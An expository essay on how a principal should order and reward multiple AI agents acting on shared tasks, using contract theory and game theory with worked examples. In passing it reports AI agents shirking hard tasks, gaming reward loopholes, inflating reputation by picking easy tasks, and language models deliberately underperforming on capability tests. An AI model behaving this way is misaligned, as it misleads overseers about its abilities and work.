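# Ordering authority among multiple AI agents whose actions affect one another

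## The problem: one task, several agents, and effects between them

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as reading files, running commands, sending messages and placing orders. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) models this as a loop in which the agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant memories, reasons, plans, acts through an external tool, and stores the result for the next round.

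One person, or one controlling program, can give a single task to several such agents. This raises two questions that don't arise with a single agent: which agent may act when, and whose action stands if two conflict. Most of the relevant theory comes from economics (contract theory and game theory) and the study of scheduling, and much of it is older than these agents.

### A shared code repository

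The clearest cases come from software, where many agents edit one repository, the shared store of a program's files and their history. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude to write a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) good enough to compile the Linux kernel. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent picked a different one, so the work was mostly divided without anyone assigning it. But compiling the kernel was a single large task, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes. Having 16 agents therefore didn't help.

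Agents often work on one repository at the same time. An agent typically submits its work as a pull request, a set of edits awaiting acceptance. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a count of 33,596 pull requests by agents, of which 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's. Overlapping pull requests do not always conflict. In the paper's replay of 716 overlapping pairs, 167 had text conflicts, but the sample was deliberately unrepresentative and gives no general rate. Concurrent work also causes problems other than text conflicts. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, found agents rediscovering what a teammate already knew, racing each other to close a task, and waiting in vain for a file that another agent had reserved.

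*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example. One developer asks an agent to make a sorting function ignore capitalization, and another asks a second agent to let the same function sort in descending order. Both agents rewrite the same line. Each version works alone, but the two do not combine, although a single line that did both jobs would have been easy to write. The researchers ran pairs of agents side by side on contradictory tasks of this kind. In 58% of the failures, each agent's change passed its own tests, but no combination of the two passed the joint tests.

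### The basic terms

The *principal* is the person or system that delegates the task and sets the agents' permissions and rewards. In the repository example, the principal is the owner, who decides whose edits to accept. In the sorting example, each agent also answers to its own developer. An *agent* is an AI system that chooses actions within its permissions. An *authorisation* is permission for a specific agent to take one kind of action at a given time, such as editing the sorting function now.

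An *externality* is an effect of one agent's action on another agent's payoff, a number that measures how well the outcome meets that agent's own objective. Overwriting another agent's bug fix is a negative externality, while writing a well-documented function that another agent can call is a positive one. Qi and colleagues point out that one agent's invented fact or wrong tool call can pass through successive rounds of interaction and cause failures far from its source.

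Actions are *complements* when each is worth more if the others are also taken, and *substitutes* when each is worth less. The economist Eyal Winter, whose work on team incentives supplies much of the relevant theory, gives the formal version in *Information among Peers and Incentives* (2024). Let p(S) be the probability that a project succeeds when the agents in group S make an effort. Efforts are complements if adding agent i to a larger group always raises that probability by more than adding i to a smaller group inside it:

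p(S ∪ {i}) − p(S) > p(T ∪ {i}) − p(T), whenever T is a proper part of S and i is outside S.

Writing a lookup function and writing the code that calls it are complementary tasks, because neither piece is much use without the other. *Optimal Incentives for Sequential Production* (Winter, 2024) illustrates substitutes with a project whose chance of success is 0, 1/3, 1/2 or 7/12 with no, one, two or three workers. Each worker adds less than the one before, with the first adding 1/3, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. Carlini's agents working on the kernel were close to perfect substitutes, since a second fix for the same bug adds nothing.

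Whether an agent helps or harms the others is easily confused with whether its help makes their own effort more or less worthwhile. The choice of an order depends heavily on the second question. In Winter's three-worker project, every worker raises the others' chance of success, which is a positive externality if they all gain from success, yet their efforts are substitutes.

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each agent, where no agent gains by changing only its own choice. Suppose the lookup function can return either a list or a dictionary, and the calling code can expect either. If both agents gain from working code, both using a list is an equilibrium, and so is both using a dictionary.

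### Delegation and its limits

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, makes roles, limits and intent clear, and sets up ways for the parties to trust one another. In this framework, the delegator keeps splitting a task until someone can check the output of every piece, for example with an automated test or a formal proof. It then finds agents for the pieces, preferably through competitive bids, and agrees terms with them, including penalties for breach and compensation for cancellation. It monitors the results or, when the stakes are high enough, the steps along the way. If an agent falters or a more urgent task needs the same resources, the delegator reassigns the work.

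Authority in this framework varies with the stakes. An agent may hold standing permissions for routine, easily undone work. Tomašev and colleagues want tighter control over actions such as deleting a database or emailing a customer. In high-stakes areas, they want permissions to last only as long as the task and sometimes to need a human's approval. An agent that delegates part of its task may pass on only the permissions that part requires, which software can arrange with narrowly scoped credentials. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds a practical reason to think of authority in terms of resources: it is hard to restrict everything an agent might do, and easier to limit which resources it can reach.

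Tomašev and colleagues consider whether parts of a task should run in parallel or in sequence. Their criteria are attributes of the task, mainly how critical and complex it is and what resources it needs. The criteria leave out how one agent's conduct affects another's incentive to work well, which contract theory and game theory can help analyze.

### Three ways to authorise agents

Mediratta and colleagues describe any way of coordinating two coding agents by its schedule, what each agent can see of the other's work, the messages they can exchange, and the rule for combining their separate changes. The three basic schemes below leave out messages, which can accompany any scheme and do not by themselves bind either agent. Rank appears twice because a principal can use it for two different purposes.

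| Scheme | What an agent knows when it chooses | Whose action stands in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel authorisation | Nothing of what the others are choosing | No agent's by right; a general rule merges the actions, rejects them or keeps one |
| Sequential authorisation | What earlier agents did | The later agent's if it may undo earlier work, otherwise the earlier agent's |
| Priority-based, rank sets rewards | The ranking; the timing determines whether it also sees others' actions | Rank leaves this open |
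| Priority-based, rank settles conflicts | The ranking; the timing determines whether it also sees others' actions | The higher-ranked agent's |

Whether authorisation is parallel or sequential depends on what the agents know of each other's work, not on when they act. Two agents who work on different days from the same old copy of the repository count as acting in parallel, because neither can respond to the other. They also need a rule for combining their edits. Mediratta and colleagues tried three: apply both sets of edits, merge them with the version-control program Git and count any conflict as failure, or let a language model try to resolve the conflict.

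The order in which agents act does not determine which one prevails in a conflict, so a scheme for taking turns also needs a rule for that. Carlini's agents claimed tasks by writing a small file that served as a simple lock. If two tried to claim the same task, the later one had to pick another, which favoured the first mover. In the sequential runs of Mediratta and colleagues, the second agent was free to rewrite what it found, and on contradictory tasks it overwrote the first agent's work in 23% of hand-offs.

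### What an incentive is for an AI agent

Contract theory was developed to describe employees, who like money and dislike effort. Its formulas contain a reward and a cost of effort, and both must be reinterpreted before they apply to software. At least three interpretations are possible, and they are not interchangeable.

The reward may be a *score in training*. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the agent's attempts and an algorithm adjusts the model towards behaviour that scores higher. A bonus for success adds points to that score, and each extra step might deduct points to account for effort. After training, the agent receives no more rewards, and the bonus affects its behaviour only through the disposition it helped form. Experiments are needed to learn whether a disposition formed under one ordering persists under another. The score can also be wrong. Tomašev and colleagues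 recall two familiar problems: designers specify the reward incompletely, or the system finds a loophole that earns a high score but defeats the purpose.

The reward may instead be an *instructed objective*, where the principal specifies in the agent's instructions what counts as success and how to weigh it against time or expense. The payoff in the theory is then whatever an agent that followed those instructions faithfully would maximise. This kind of incentive is the easiest to change, but its effect is probably the least certain because it depends on how literally the agent follows the text.

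The reward may also be a *payment to the firm that runs the agent*. This case is closest to the original theory, because a firm does respond to money. The firm's effort is the computing it buys, which depends on which model it runs and how many tokens (the units of text by which providers commonly bill) it lets the model use on the task. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses this case with a linear contract, which gives the agent's side a fixed share of the output's value. When the share rises past a threshold, the best choice of model changes. The paper also cites an observation by Bu and Ma that billing by the token gives too little incentive for effort the customer cannot see. The paper's tests matched its predictions fairly well, but they used simple learning algorithms as principal and agent, so they provide little evidence so far about real firms.

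### When the agents share the principal's aim

If every agent's payoff is the same as the principal's, the combination of actions that is best for the principal is an equilibrium, because no agent could raise the shared payoff by deviating alone. The agents therefore don't need bonuses, but they can still fail to coordinate. For example, if both agents have settled on lists when it would be better for both to use a dictionary, neither can improve the result by switching alone. Ordering the agents solves this problem, because one chooses first and the other sees that choice before it starts.

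Current systems struggle even with this modest problem. *CooperBench*, a study of coding agents by Khatua and colleagues, found three recurring causes of failure, which *AECP* (2026) summarises. Agents ignored plans their partners had shared, failed to make changes they had promised, or never exchanged the information needed for a joint decision, all of which can happen even when agents have the same aims.

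Once aims diverge, the principal's preferred outcome may no longer be an equilibrium, and better information will not fix that. An agent may do best by leaving the hard part to somebody else. If rank brings advantages, an agent may gain by exaggerating its fitness for a high one. Winter (2024) argues in *Incentives in Organizations* that the principal has to design the incentives for all agents jointly, since each agent's best choice depends on what the others have reason to do. In *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities* (2024), he points out that rewards can have a non-monotonic effect on a team's performance, so larger rewards may at some point reduce it, and that externalities between the members are enough to cause this without any special psychology.

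Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they expect this to change as agents come to act for different users and organisations whose objectives the other parties do not know. The two developers in the sorting example already have different requests. Objectives can also diverge within a single firm's system if each agent's score depends on its own piece of the work. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a report from the coding-software company Cursor, Lin describes agents of equal status that avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, while no agent took responsibility for the hard problems. This could be free-riding or the result of a prompt that happened to encourage it, and Lin's account does not distinguish between the two.

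### Tests of sound incentives

A scheme can give agents a reason to do what the principal wants in several senses, some stronger than others. In the weakest sense, the wanted action is each agent's best choice if all the others do what is wanted of them, which makes the wanted outcome an equilibrium. This does little to ensure that outcome if there is also an equilibrium in which every agent shirks because it expects the others to.

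A stricter principal therefore asks for *unique implementation*, meaning rewards under which the wanted outcome is the only equilibrium. An even stricter principal requires the wanted action to be a *dominant strategy* for each agent, meaning it is best whatever the others do. An agent with a dominant strategy doesn't need to predict what the other agents will do, which is useful when they are unfamiliar software. The equilibrium is unique if the wanted action is strictly better for every agent whatever the others do, but it can also be unique when some agents have no dominant strategy.

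In *Information among Peers and Incentives*, Winter requires only that everyone work in some equilibrium, while in *Incentives and Discrimination* (2024) he requires that everyone work in every equilibrium. The stricter standard takes larger rewards, so a comparison of parallel and sequential authorisation is valid only if it holds both to the same standard. For agents who act in turn, *subgame-perfect equilibrium* adds the requirement that each agent's plan be its best choice at every point the sequence could reach, including points the agents never expect to reach. This rules out threats that an agent would have no reason to carry out.

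The principal wants to give the smallest total reward that gets the task done, and it also loses time when agents wait for one another. Where no rewards change hands, a useful measure is the *price of anarchy*, which is how many times worse the worst equilibrium is than the best possible outcome.

The last test is whether agents do best by reporting their capability truthfully when the order depends on it. Capability may mean exerting effort easily, having a large effect on success, foresight or bargaining strength. Records and examinations can only partly replace truthful reports. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks, and they cite experiments in which language models deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities.

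### Two illustrations

Two small examples make these tests concrete. Both are illustrations, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and neither describes a measured system.

In the *joint project*, two agents each choose to work or to shirk. Work costs an agent 1. The project succeeds with probability 1 if both work, 1/2 if one does, and 1/4 if neither does. This is the two-agent case of the model in *Incentives and Discrimination*: each agent has its own task, the task surely succeeds if the agent works and succeeds half the time if it shirks, and the project needs both tasks. One can picture the lookup function and its caller, with work meaning thorough testing and shirking meaning the submission of a first draft. The principal sees only whether the whole project succeeds. It can promise each agent a *bonus*, a reward that it pays only in that event. An agent with a bonus of b then has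 these expected payoffs:

| | The other agent works | The other agent shirks |
|---|---|---|
| This agent works | b − 1 | b/2 − 1 |
| This agent shirks | b/2 | b/4 |

The first agent to work raises the chance of success by 1/4 and the second raises it by 1/2, so their efforts are complements. An agent that works also doubles the other's chance of a bonus, which is a positive externality. The principal wants to get both agents to work while paying the smallest total bonus.

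In the *shared resource*, two agents draw on something that gets worse with use, such as a computing service that slows down under load. Agent 1 uses q₁ units and agent 2 uses q₂. Each unit in use yields 12 − q₁ − q₂, so agent i earns qᵢ(12 − q₁ − q₂). If total use is Q, the two together earn Q(12 − Q), which peaks at 36 when Q = 6 and falls to zero at Q = 12. Their joint earnings are the same whether they split the 6 units evenly or one takes 5 and the other 1.

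Here the externality is negative. Each extra unit that agent 1 uses lowers the yield on all of agent 2's units, for a total loss of q₂ that agent 1's payoff does not include. The amounts are also substitutes, because the more one agent uses, the less a further unit is worth to the other. The principal wants total use to be 6. In this example it pays no bonus and can only set permissions, which determine who may draw on the resource, in what order, and who gives way.

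## Authorising all agents at once

Agents authorised in parallel must guess what the others will do. In the joint project, whether anyone works depends on those guesses. In the shared resource, the guesses lead to a single outcome, and the problem is that each agent ignores the harm it does to the other.

### The joint project has two equilibria

An agent that expects its partner to work earns b − 1 by working and b/2 by shirking, so it works if its bonus b is at least 2. With a bonus of 2 each, the payoffs are:

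| | The other agent works | The other agent shirks |
|---|---|---|
| This agent works | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| This agent shirks | 1 | 1/2 |

Both working is an equilibrium, but a weak one, because an agent whose partner works earns 1 whether it works or shirks. A slightly larger bonus would make working the better choice. Both shirking is also an equilibrium, and a firmer one, because an agent that switches to working alone gets 0 instead of 1/2. Both agents and the principal would prefer that both agents work, since the project then succeeds for certain and each agent earns more. If both shirk, it succeeds only a quarter of the time.

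The larger the bonus, the less an agent needs to trust its partner to work. Let p be the probability an agent assigns to its partner working. Its own work then raises the chance of success by (1 + p)/4 on average, so with a bonus of b, working is worth its cost of 1 if p ≥ 4/b − 1. At a bonus of 2, the agent must be certain that its partner will work. At 2.5 it needs to be 60% sure, and at 3 a one-third chance is enough. Eliminating the bad equilibrium costs more, but less with unequal bonuses than with equal ones.

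### The shared resource and a charge for harm

In the shared resource, agent 1 earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂). For any given q₂, this is largest at q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2, and the same holds for agent 2 with the subscripts swapped. Both conditions hold only when each agent uses 4. Total use is then 8, so each unit yields 4 and each agent earns 16. The joint yield is 32, although 36 was possible.

The agents don't stay at the efficient 3 units each because either can earn more by using more while the other stays at 3. When both use 3, each earns 18. If agent 1 instead uses 4.5, its best choice when agent 2 uses 3, its earnings rise to 20.25 and agent 2's fall to 13.5. Agent 2 loses twice as much as agent 1 gains.

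The principal can correct this by charging each agent 3 per unit, which is the harm an extra unit does at the efficient point. Agent 1 then maximises q₁(9 − q₁ − q₂), and both agents choose 3. The joint yield is 36 again, and the principal collects 18 of it in charges. The principal can refund that money without changing the agents' choices, provided an agent's refund doesn't depend on its own use. If each agent is refunded 9, each ends up with 18, more than the 16 it had without the charge.

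Economists call this a Pigouvian charge, after Arthur Pigou. It has to equal the harm per unit at the efficient point. A charge of 4, the harm per unit in the uncorrected equilibrium, would cut total use to 5⅓, and the joint yield would be about 35.6. For AI agents, the charge could be a price per request to the firms that run them, a deduction from a training score, or an instruction to treat each unit used as a loss of 3. A principal that can only set permissions can instead cap each agent at 3 units. Both agents would use their full quota, so the cap works equally well in this symmetric example.

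### The price of anarchy

In the shared resource with two agents, the price of anarchy (the best outcome relative to the worst equilibrium) is 36/32, or 1.125. With n agents, each uses 12/(n + 1) units, and the best possible yield is (n + 1)²/(4n) times what they get. This ratio is about 3 for ten agents and 4.5 for sixteen, and it grows without limit. In the joint project with bonuses of 2, the worst equilibrium has a quarter of the best chance of success, so the price of anarchy measured by the chance of success is 4.

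In some settings, the inefficiency from letting agents choose for themselves is limited, however many agents there are. In a *linear congestion game*, each agent has a fixed job and chooses which resources to use for it, and each resource delays its users in proportion to their number. George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias showed in 2005 that total delay in any equilibrium of such a game is at most 5/2 times the minimum.

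To prove this, suppose each resource delays every agent on it by one minute for each agent using it. Let n be the number of agents on a resource in equilibrium and m the number on it in the best arrangement. Total delay is the sum of n² over all resources in equilibrium and the sum of m² in the best arrangement.

1. In equilibrium, no agent gains by switching alone to the resources it would use in the best arrangement. It would find at most n + 1 users on each of them, counting itself. Adding up this condition over all agents gives: sum of n² ≤ sum of m(n + 1).
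2. For whole numbers, m(n + 1) is never more than (5/3)m² + (1/3)n².
3. So the equilibrium delay is at most 5/3 of the minimum plus 1/3 of itself. Subtracting that third from both sides leaves 2/3 of the equilibrium delay on the left, which gives the factor 5/2.

Three agents are enough to reach the ceiling. Suppose there are six servers, A1 to A3 and B1 to B3. Agent 1 can do its job with either A1 and B1 or A2, A3 and B2. Agent 2 can use either A2 and B2 or A1, A3 and B3. Agent 3 can use either A3 and B3 or A1, A2 and B1. If all three take the two-server option, nobody shares a server and each waits 2 minutes. If all three take the three-server option, each waits 5 minutes. An agent that switched back alone would share its A server with two others and its B server with one, and would still wait 5 minutes, so the three-server arrangement is an equilibrium.

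The shared resource has no such ceiling because its agents choose how much to use, whereas agents in a congestion game choose only where to do a fixed amount of work. This suggests that letting agents work in parallel is less risky when the principal fixes the size of each agent's job.

### Sharing out what the team earns

The principal paid the bonuses in the joint project, but agents run by different firms might have to divide whatever the project earns. Suppose success is worth 3. The best outcome is for both agents to work, which has a net value of 3 − 2 = 1, compared with 0.5 if one works and 0.75 if neither does. But each agent needs a bonus of 2, and there is only 3 to divide. Fines that the agents pay one another for failure don't help, because an agent is motivated by the gap between its pay on success and on failure, and the two agents' gaps always add up to 3.

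Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, found that this problem is general when agents can vary their effort smoothly and only the team's total output is visible. No rule that shares out exactly the team's output makes efficient effort an equilibrium. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof in full. Its main step supposes that output falls by a small amount ε below the efficient level. Any of the n agents could have caused this by slacking a little, and total output doesn't show which one did. To deter them all, the rule must cut every agent's pay by at least what that agent would have saved in effort. At the efficient level the last bit of effort costs as much as it produces, so each agent's saving is roughly ε. Total pay must therefore fall by roughly nε, but if pay always equals output, it falls by only ε.

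A quicker argument is that each agent would have to receive the whole of every extra unit of output, which n agents cannot all do. Border warns that this argument covers only rules without jumps or kinks. The longer proof also rules out schemes with sudden penalties.

Holmstrom's remedy brings in a principal from outside the team, so that pay no longer has to add up to output. In Border's version, each agent gets a fixed sum, somewhat more than its effort costs, if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing if output falls short. In the joint project, an outsider could charge each agent a fee of 1/2 to take part, collect the 3 if the project succeeds, and pay out 2 to each. If both work, the outsider breaks even and each agent nets 1/2. But the outsider earns 1 if the project fails, so it must be unable to make it fail. The agents can also still settle on both shirking.

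An outsider is necessary because the team can't easily punish itself. The online notes *Holmstrom (1999)* describe a rule that makes each member bear the whole of any shortfall, but note that it would not survive renegotiation. After a shortfall, the members would all gain by abandoning the rule and sharing what was left.

The theorem also has exceptions. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that Holmstrom's remedy can fail if agents are risk-averse, but that such agents can sometimes do without an outsider. They can use a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them when output is low. Battaglini, in *Joint Production in Teams*, studies output that has several measurable dimensions. If each of n agents chooses one kind of effort, a rule that divides all of the output, and no more, among them can almost always achieve efficiency when there are more than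 n/(n − 1) dimensions. Three dimensions are therefore enough for two agents, and two are enough for any larger team.

The theorem probably matters less for AI agents than its fame suggests. Its proof assumes that nobody knows who did what, but software can often record this. A training score also doesn't have to come out of a budget, so a designer can credit every agent with the team's full result. This gives each agent the incentive that the theorem rules out when the reward is money that must be divided. The coordination problem of the joint project remains. The theorem applies fully to independent firms that pool their agents, see only the joint result, and split the revenue.

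### Public, private and conditional offers

Outside firms can also refuse to take part, and they may not know what the principal has offered the others. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) analyses both complications. In its model, the principal offers each agent an amount of trade and a payment, and the agents simultaneously accept or reject. Each agent's payoff depends on everyone's trades. When agents share a resource, a trade can be a number of units of that resource.

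Suppose the offers are public and the principal sells each agent 3 units for 18. An agent that refuses earns nothing, whatever the other does, so both accept. The principal collects the full 36 and has an incentive to choose the efficient amount.

Suppose instead that each agent sees only its own offer. Once agent 1 has bought 3 units, the principal can earn more by selling agent 2 a bundle of 4.5 units instead of 3, since the larger bundle is worth 20.25 to agent 2. Agent 1's 3 units are then worth only 13.5. Agent 1 can foresee this, so it will not pay 18 for them. Segal assumes that an agent who gets a surprising offer still believes the others got the offers it expected. On that assumption, the only equilibrium is 4 units each with a joint yield of 32, so secret deals cause the same loss as letting the agents choose for themselves.

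Public offers can be inefficient for a different reason, which is that the principal gains from making refusal unattractive. Its profit is the total surplus minus what the agents would get by refusing. If an agent that refuses has to use a slower service, and that service also gets clogged when other agents accept, the principal has an incentive to oversell. If refusers benefit from what the others do, for example because they can read a report the others helped write, the principal contracts for too little. Segal proves both results for cases where the surplus depends only on total trade and all agents trade in the same increments. The loss under public offers comes from effects on agents that refuse, while the loss under private offers comes from effects on agents that take part. Private offers can therefore be more efficient if others' trades affect refusers more than participants.

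The principal can avoid both problems if it can make each agent's deal publicly conditional on the other agents' replies. If everyone accepts, the principal carries out the efficient plan. If one agent refuses, the principal does whatever is worst for that agent. When agents benefit from each other's trades, that means cancelling all the deals. When each agent's trades harm the others, it means trading as much as possible with everyone else. Because everyone accepts, the principal never has to carry out the threat, and it no longer needs to distort the plan to make refusal unattractive. Segal adds that suitable payments in the cases where some agents refuse can make universal acceptance the only equilibrium. The result is efficient in that it maximises the combined gains of the principal and the agents, but the agents keep none of the extra gain, and effects on third parties are ignored.

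The scheme is fragile in large groups. Suppose each agent's reply has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the principal treats silence as refusal. All replies then arrive 90% of the time for 10 agents, 37% for 100, and less than 1% for 500. With 500 agents, the principal would carry out its threat almost every time, against agents that had done nothing wrong. It therefore has to soften the threat, and each agent comes to see that its own answer barely affects the total. Segal proves that the inefficiency returns in the limit if the expected number of lost replies grows without bound, even if the chance of losing any one reply goes to zero. For software agents, timeouts and dropped messages would have the same effect.

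### How many agents to authorise

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, asks how large a parallel team should be when the principal can judge only its combined output. Each of n identical agents chooses an effort e at a cost of ½ce². The principal sees total effort plus random noise with variance G(n)σ², where G(n) rises more and more steeply as the team grows. The principal pays each agent a fixed sum plus b times this noisy measure. Agents dislike variable pay to a degree r, and the principal must compensate them for it. Each agent's best effort is b/c, whatever the others do.

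If each unit of output sells for q, the best rate of pay for a given team size is

b = q / (1 + rcG(n)σ²).

Adding agents makes the measure noisier and the incentive weaker. The best team size satisfies nG′(n) − G(n) = 1/(rcσ²), so the team should shrink if measurement gets noisier, effort gets costlier, or agents become more risk-averse. If G(n) = n², the best size is n = 1/√(rcσ²). With rcσ² = 0.01, the best team has ten agents, and if the noise variance quadruples, it has five. The best rate of pay is q/2 in both cases. Ray shows that this rate stays constant exactly when G is a constant multiple of a power of n, and recommends adjusting the team's size rather than its rewards.

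Ray then adds a supervisor, an AI agent that must also be paid and whose effort reduces the noise. A supervisor is worth hiring only if it makes a larger team worthwhile. When G(n) = n², his formulas imply that the supervised team must be more than twice the size of the unsupervised one.

The model's weak point is its assumption that agents are risk-averse. Ray justifies it by arguing that a very low payoff might exhaust an agent's budget and shut it down, and he also uses r to represent a preference for safety. The second reading is doubtful, since an agent could dislike variable pay and still be careless about harm. If r is zero, the model has no best team size, because every additional agent adds to profit. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average score and gives no weight to its variance, so an agent trained that way seems much closer to r = 0. Ray describes the agents as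 self-learning, but the equations contain no learning, and he doesn't test them on real systems. He expects the direction of his results to hold for unequal agents, though pay would probably no longer be constant. In the main model the agents' outputs add up, so it can't produce the mutual shirking seen in the joint project, but Ray reports that the findings extend to complementary efforts.

### Speed, and no advantage in being early

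Agents can finish sooner by working in parallel. If three independent pieces take 10, 20 and 30 minutes, agents working at the same time finish in 30 minutes, while agents taking turns need 60. The saving disappears when the pieces aren't separate, as happened with Carlini's kernel bug. Agents that need several files at once can also deadlock, each holding a file that another is waiting for. Trials with language models have reproduced this problem.

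Parallel authorisation also removes any reason to rush. No agent sees another's choice before making its own, so an agent can't claim a large share of the resource early and leave the other to adjust. Because the timing of its choice doesn't affect what it earns, an agent can use its full time for thinking or testing, and the firm that runs it gains nothing by paying for a faster model just to choose first.

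This holds only if the rule for settling conflicts also ignores arrival times. If a repository keeps whichever edit arrives first, agents will race even if they can't see one another's work. Carlini's lock files also favoured whichever agent claimed first. A principal can prevent this by collecting submissions until a deadline, then choosing between conflicting ones by test results or at random.

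## Authorising agents one after another

When agents act in turn, a later agent can respond to what an earlier one did, and the earlier one can plan for that response. In the joint project case, this lowers what the principal pays and removes the equilibrium in which both agents shirk. In the shared resource case, it lets the first agent take more and leaves the second worse off.

### Backward induction

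Game theorists use *backward induction* to predict what agents acting in sequence will do. The method starts with the last agent and finds its best choice for everything it might see when its turn comes. The agent before it can do the same calculation, so it knows how the last agent will respond to each of its own choices, and it picks the one that turns out best for itself. Repeating this back to the first agent gives every agent a full plan, and together these plans form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos note in *The Curse of Simultaneity* that the method gives a unique answer if no agent ever faces a tie between its best options.

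The calculation grows quickly with the number of agents. If ten agents each choose between two actions, there are 1,023 situations to consider, and with twenty agents there are more than a million.

### Smaller bonuses in the joint project

In the joint project, suppose agent 2 moves second and has a bonus just above 2. If agent 1 worked, agent 2 works too, because this raises the chance of success from 1/2 to 1, which is worth slightly more to it than the cost of working, 1. If agent 1 shirked, agent 2 also shirks, because working would raise the chance only from 1/4 to 1/2, which is worth about half that cost.

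Agent 1 can foresee this. If it works, the project is certain to succeed, and if it shirks, the chance of success is 1/4. With a bonus of b, it expects b − 1 from working and b/4 from shirking, so it works if b is more than 4/3. The two bonuses total 10/3, whereas parallel authorisation needs 4. Sequential authorisation also removes the equilibrium in which both agents shirk, which remains under parallel authorisation even at the higher total.

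*Optimal incentives for sequential production processes* (2006), Winter's paper on the subject, solves this problem for n agents with one task each, where working costs c and a neglected task succeeds with probability a. The smallest bonus that makes universal work the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is, for the agent in place i,

bᵢ = c / (1 − aⁿ⁻ⁱ⁺¹),

or, strictly, an amount just above this. The exponent counts agent i and everyone after it. If agent i shirks, all of them shirk, and the chance of success falls from 1 to a raised to that power. The earlier an agent moves, the more agents can react to it, and the less the principal has to pay it.

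With five agents, c = 1 and a = 1/2, the bonuses are about 1.03, 1.07, 1.14, 1.33 and 2. They add up to about 6.6, compared with 10 in parallel. However long the chain, the bonuses exceed the agents' costs by at most about 1.61 in total, whereas in parallel they exceed them by 1 per agent. Although the agents are identical, the last one always earns the most because no agent moves after it to punish it for shirking.

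Winter extends the result to any project in which the agents' efforts are complements. Each agent's bonus then equals its cost of effort divided by the difference between the chance of success if every agent works and the chance if only the agents before it work.

Paying the later agent too much can make the earlier one shirk. With bonuses of 1.5 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2, both work. If the principal raises agent 2's bonus to 5, agent 2 works even after seeing agent 1 shirk. Agent 1 then earns 0.75 by shirking and 0.5 by working, so it shirks, and the chance of success drops from 1 to 1/2. Winter warns that rewards can have non-monotonic effects like this in teams generally.

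In the joint project, getting only one agent to work would cost the principal more than getting both to work, because an agent that works alone raises the chance of success only from 1/4 to 1/2 and so needs a bonus of 4. Winter proves that when neglected tasks are unlikely to succeed, the cheapest way to reach a lower target is still to get everyone to work. When a neglected task usually succeeds anyway, a principal with a modest target should instead pay some agents and give the others nothing. If a is 0.9, for example, getting one agent to work costs about 11.1 and getting both to work costs about 15.3.

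### No saving when efforts are substitutes

Suppose instead that the project succeeds with probability 0 if neither agent works, 3/4 if one works and 1 if both work. The second worker now adds only 1/4 to the probability of success, so in parallel each agent needs a bonus of 4 to work alongside the other, for a total of 8.

Having the agents act in sequence takes longer than having them act in parallel and saves the principal no money. Agent 2 needs a bonus of 4 to work after agent 1 has worked. At that bonus, it would have even more reason to work if agent 1 had shirked, because its effort would then add 3/4. Agent 1's shirking therefore wouldn't make agent 2 shirk, so agent 1 also needs 4. Winter shows that this holds whenever efforts are substitutes. In his three-worker project, where the third worker adds only 1/12, every agent needs a bonus of 12 times its cost, regardless of what it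 can see of the others' work.

The principal may do better with one agent. A single agent works for a bonus of 4/3 and succeeds three times in four, so the principal pays 1 on average. Adding the second agent raises the average payment to 8 and the probability of success by 1/4. The principal gains from this only if success is worth more than 28, although the second agent's effort is worth its cost once success is worth more than 4.

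If the bonuses are too small to make both agents work, their order determines which one works. With bonuses of 2 each, agent 2 works only if agent 1 has not, so agent 1 shirks and leaves the job to agent 2.

### First contributors who free-ride

Hal Varian showed in 1994 that the same thing happens with public goods, which benefit everyone whoever contributes to them. One example is a test suite shared by several firms' agents. Suppose two agents can add hours of work to the suite, and agent A values a total of G hours at 10 ln G while agent B values it at 8 ln G. Each hour an agent adds reduces its own payoff by 1. Working alone, A would add 10 hours and B would add 8.

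If A and B choose at the same time, A puts in 10 hours and B puts in none, because B wants no more than 8 hours in total. If A moves first, it can put in nothing and leave B to supply 8, which makes the suite smaller. A gets about 20.8 this way, compared with 13.0 if it supplies the 10 hours itself. If B moves first, it contributes nothing and A still supplies 10. Varian proved that contributing in sequence never produces more of the good than contributing at the same time.

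He also found a remedy for two agents with payoffs of this form. Before contributing, each agent names a rate at which it will subsidise the other's contributions. Supplying an hour directly costs an agent 1, while a 10% subsidy costs it only 0.1 for each hour the other supplies. Each therefore has a reason to subsidise, and in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium the agents together supply the efficient amount.

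People free-ride less than the theory predicts. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) ran the two-person game as an experiment in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*. In one version, contributions were lower when players contributed in sequence, as predicted, but first movers did not gain the predicted advantage. A common explanation is that people are unwilling to contribute after someone else has refused to. An AI agent that follows its instructions to maximise a score might lack this reluctance, and the theory would then fit it better than it fits people.

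### The shared resource and competition for a prize

In the shared resource, agent 2's best response to q₁ is (12 − q₁)/2. If agent 1 moves first and foresees this, it earns q₁(12 − q₁)/2, which is largest when q₁ = 6. Agent 2 then takes 3. Each unit yields 3, so agent 1 earns 18 and agent 2 earns 9. The joint yield of 27 is less than the 32 from parallel use and the maximum possible 36.

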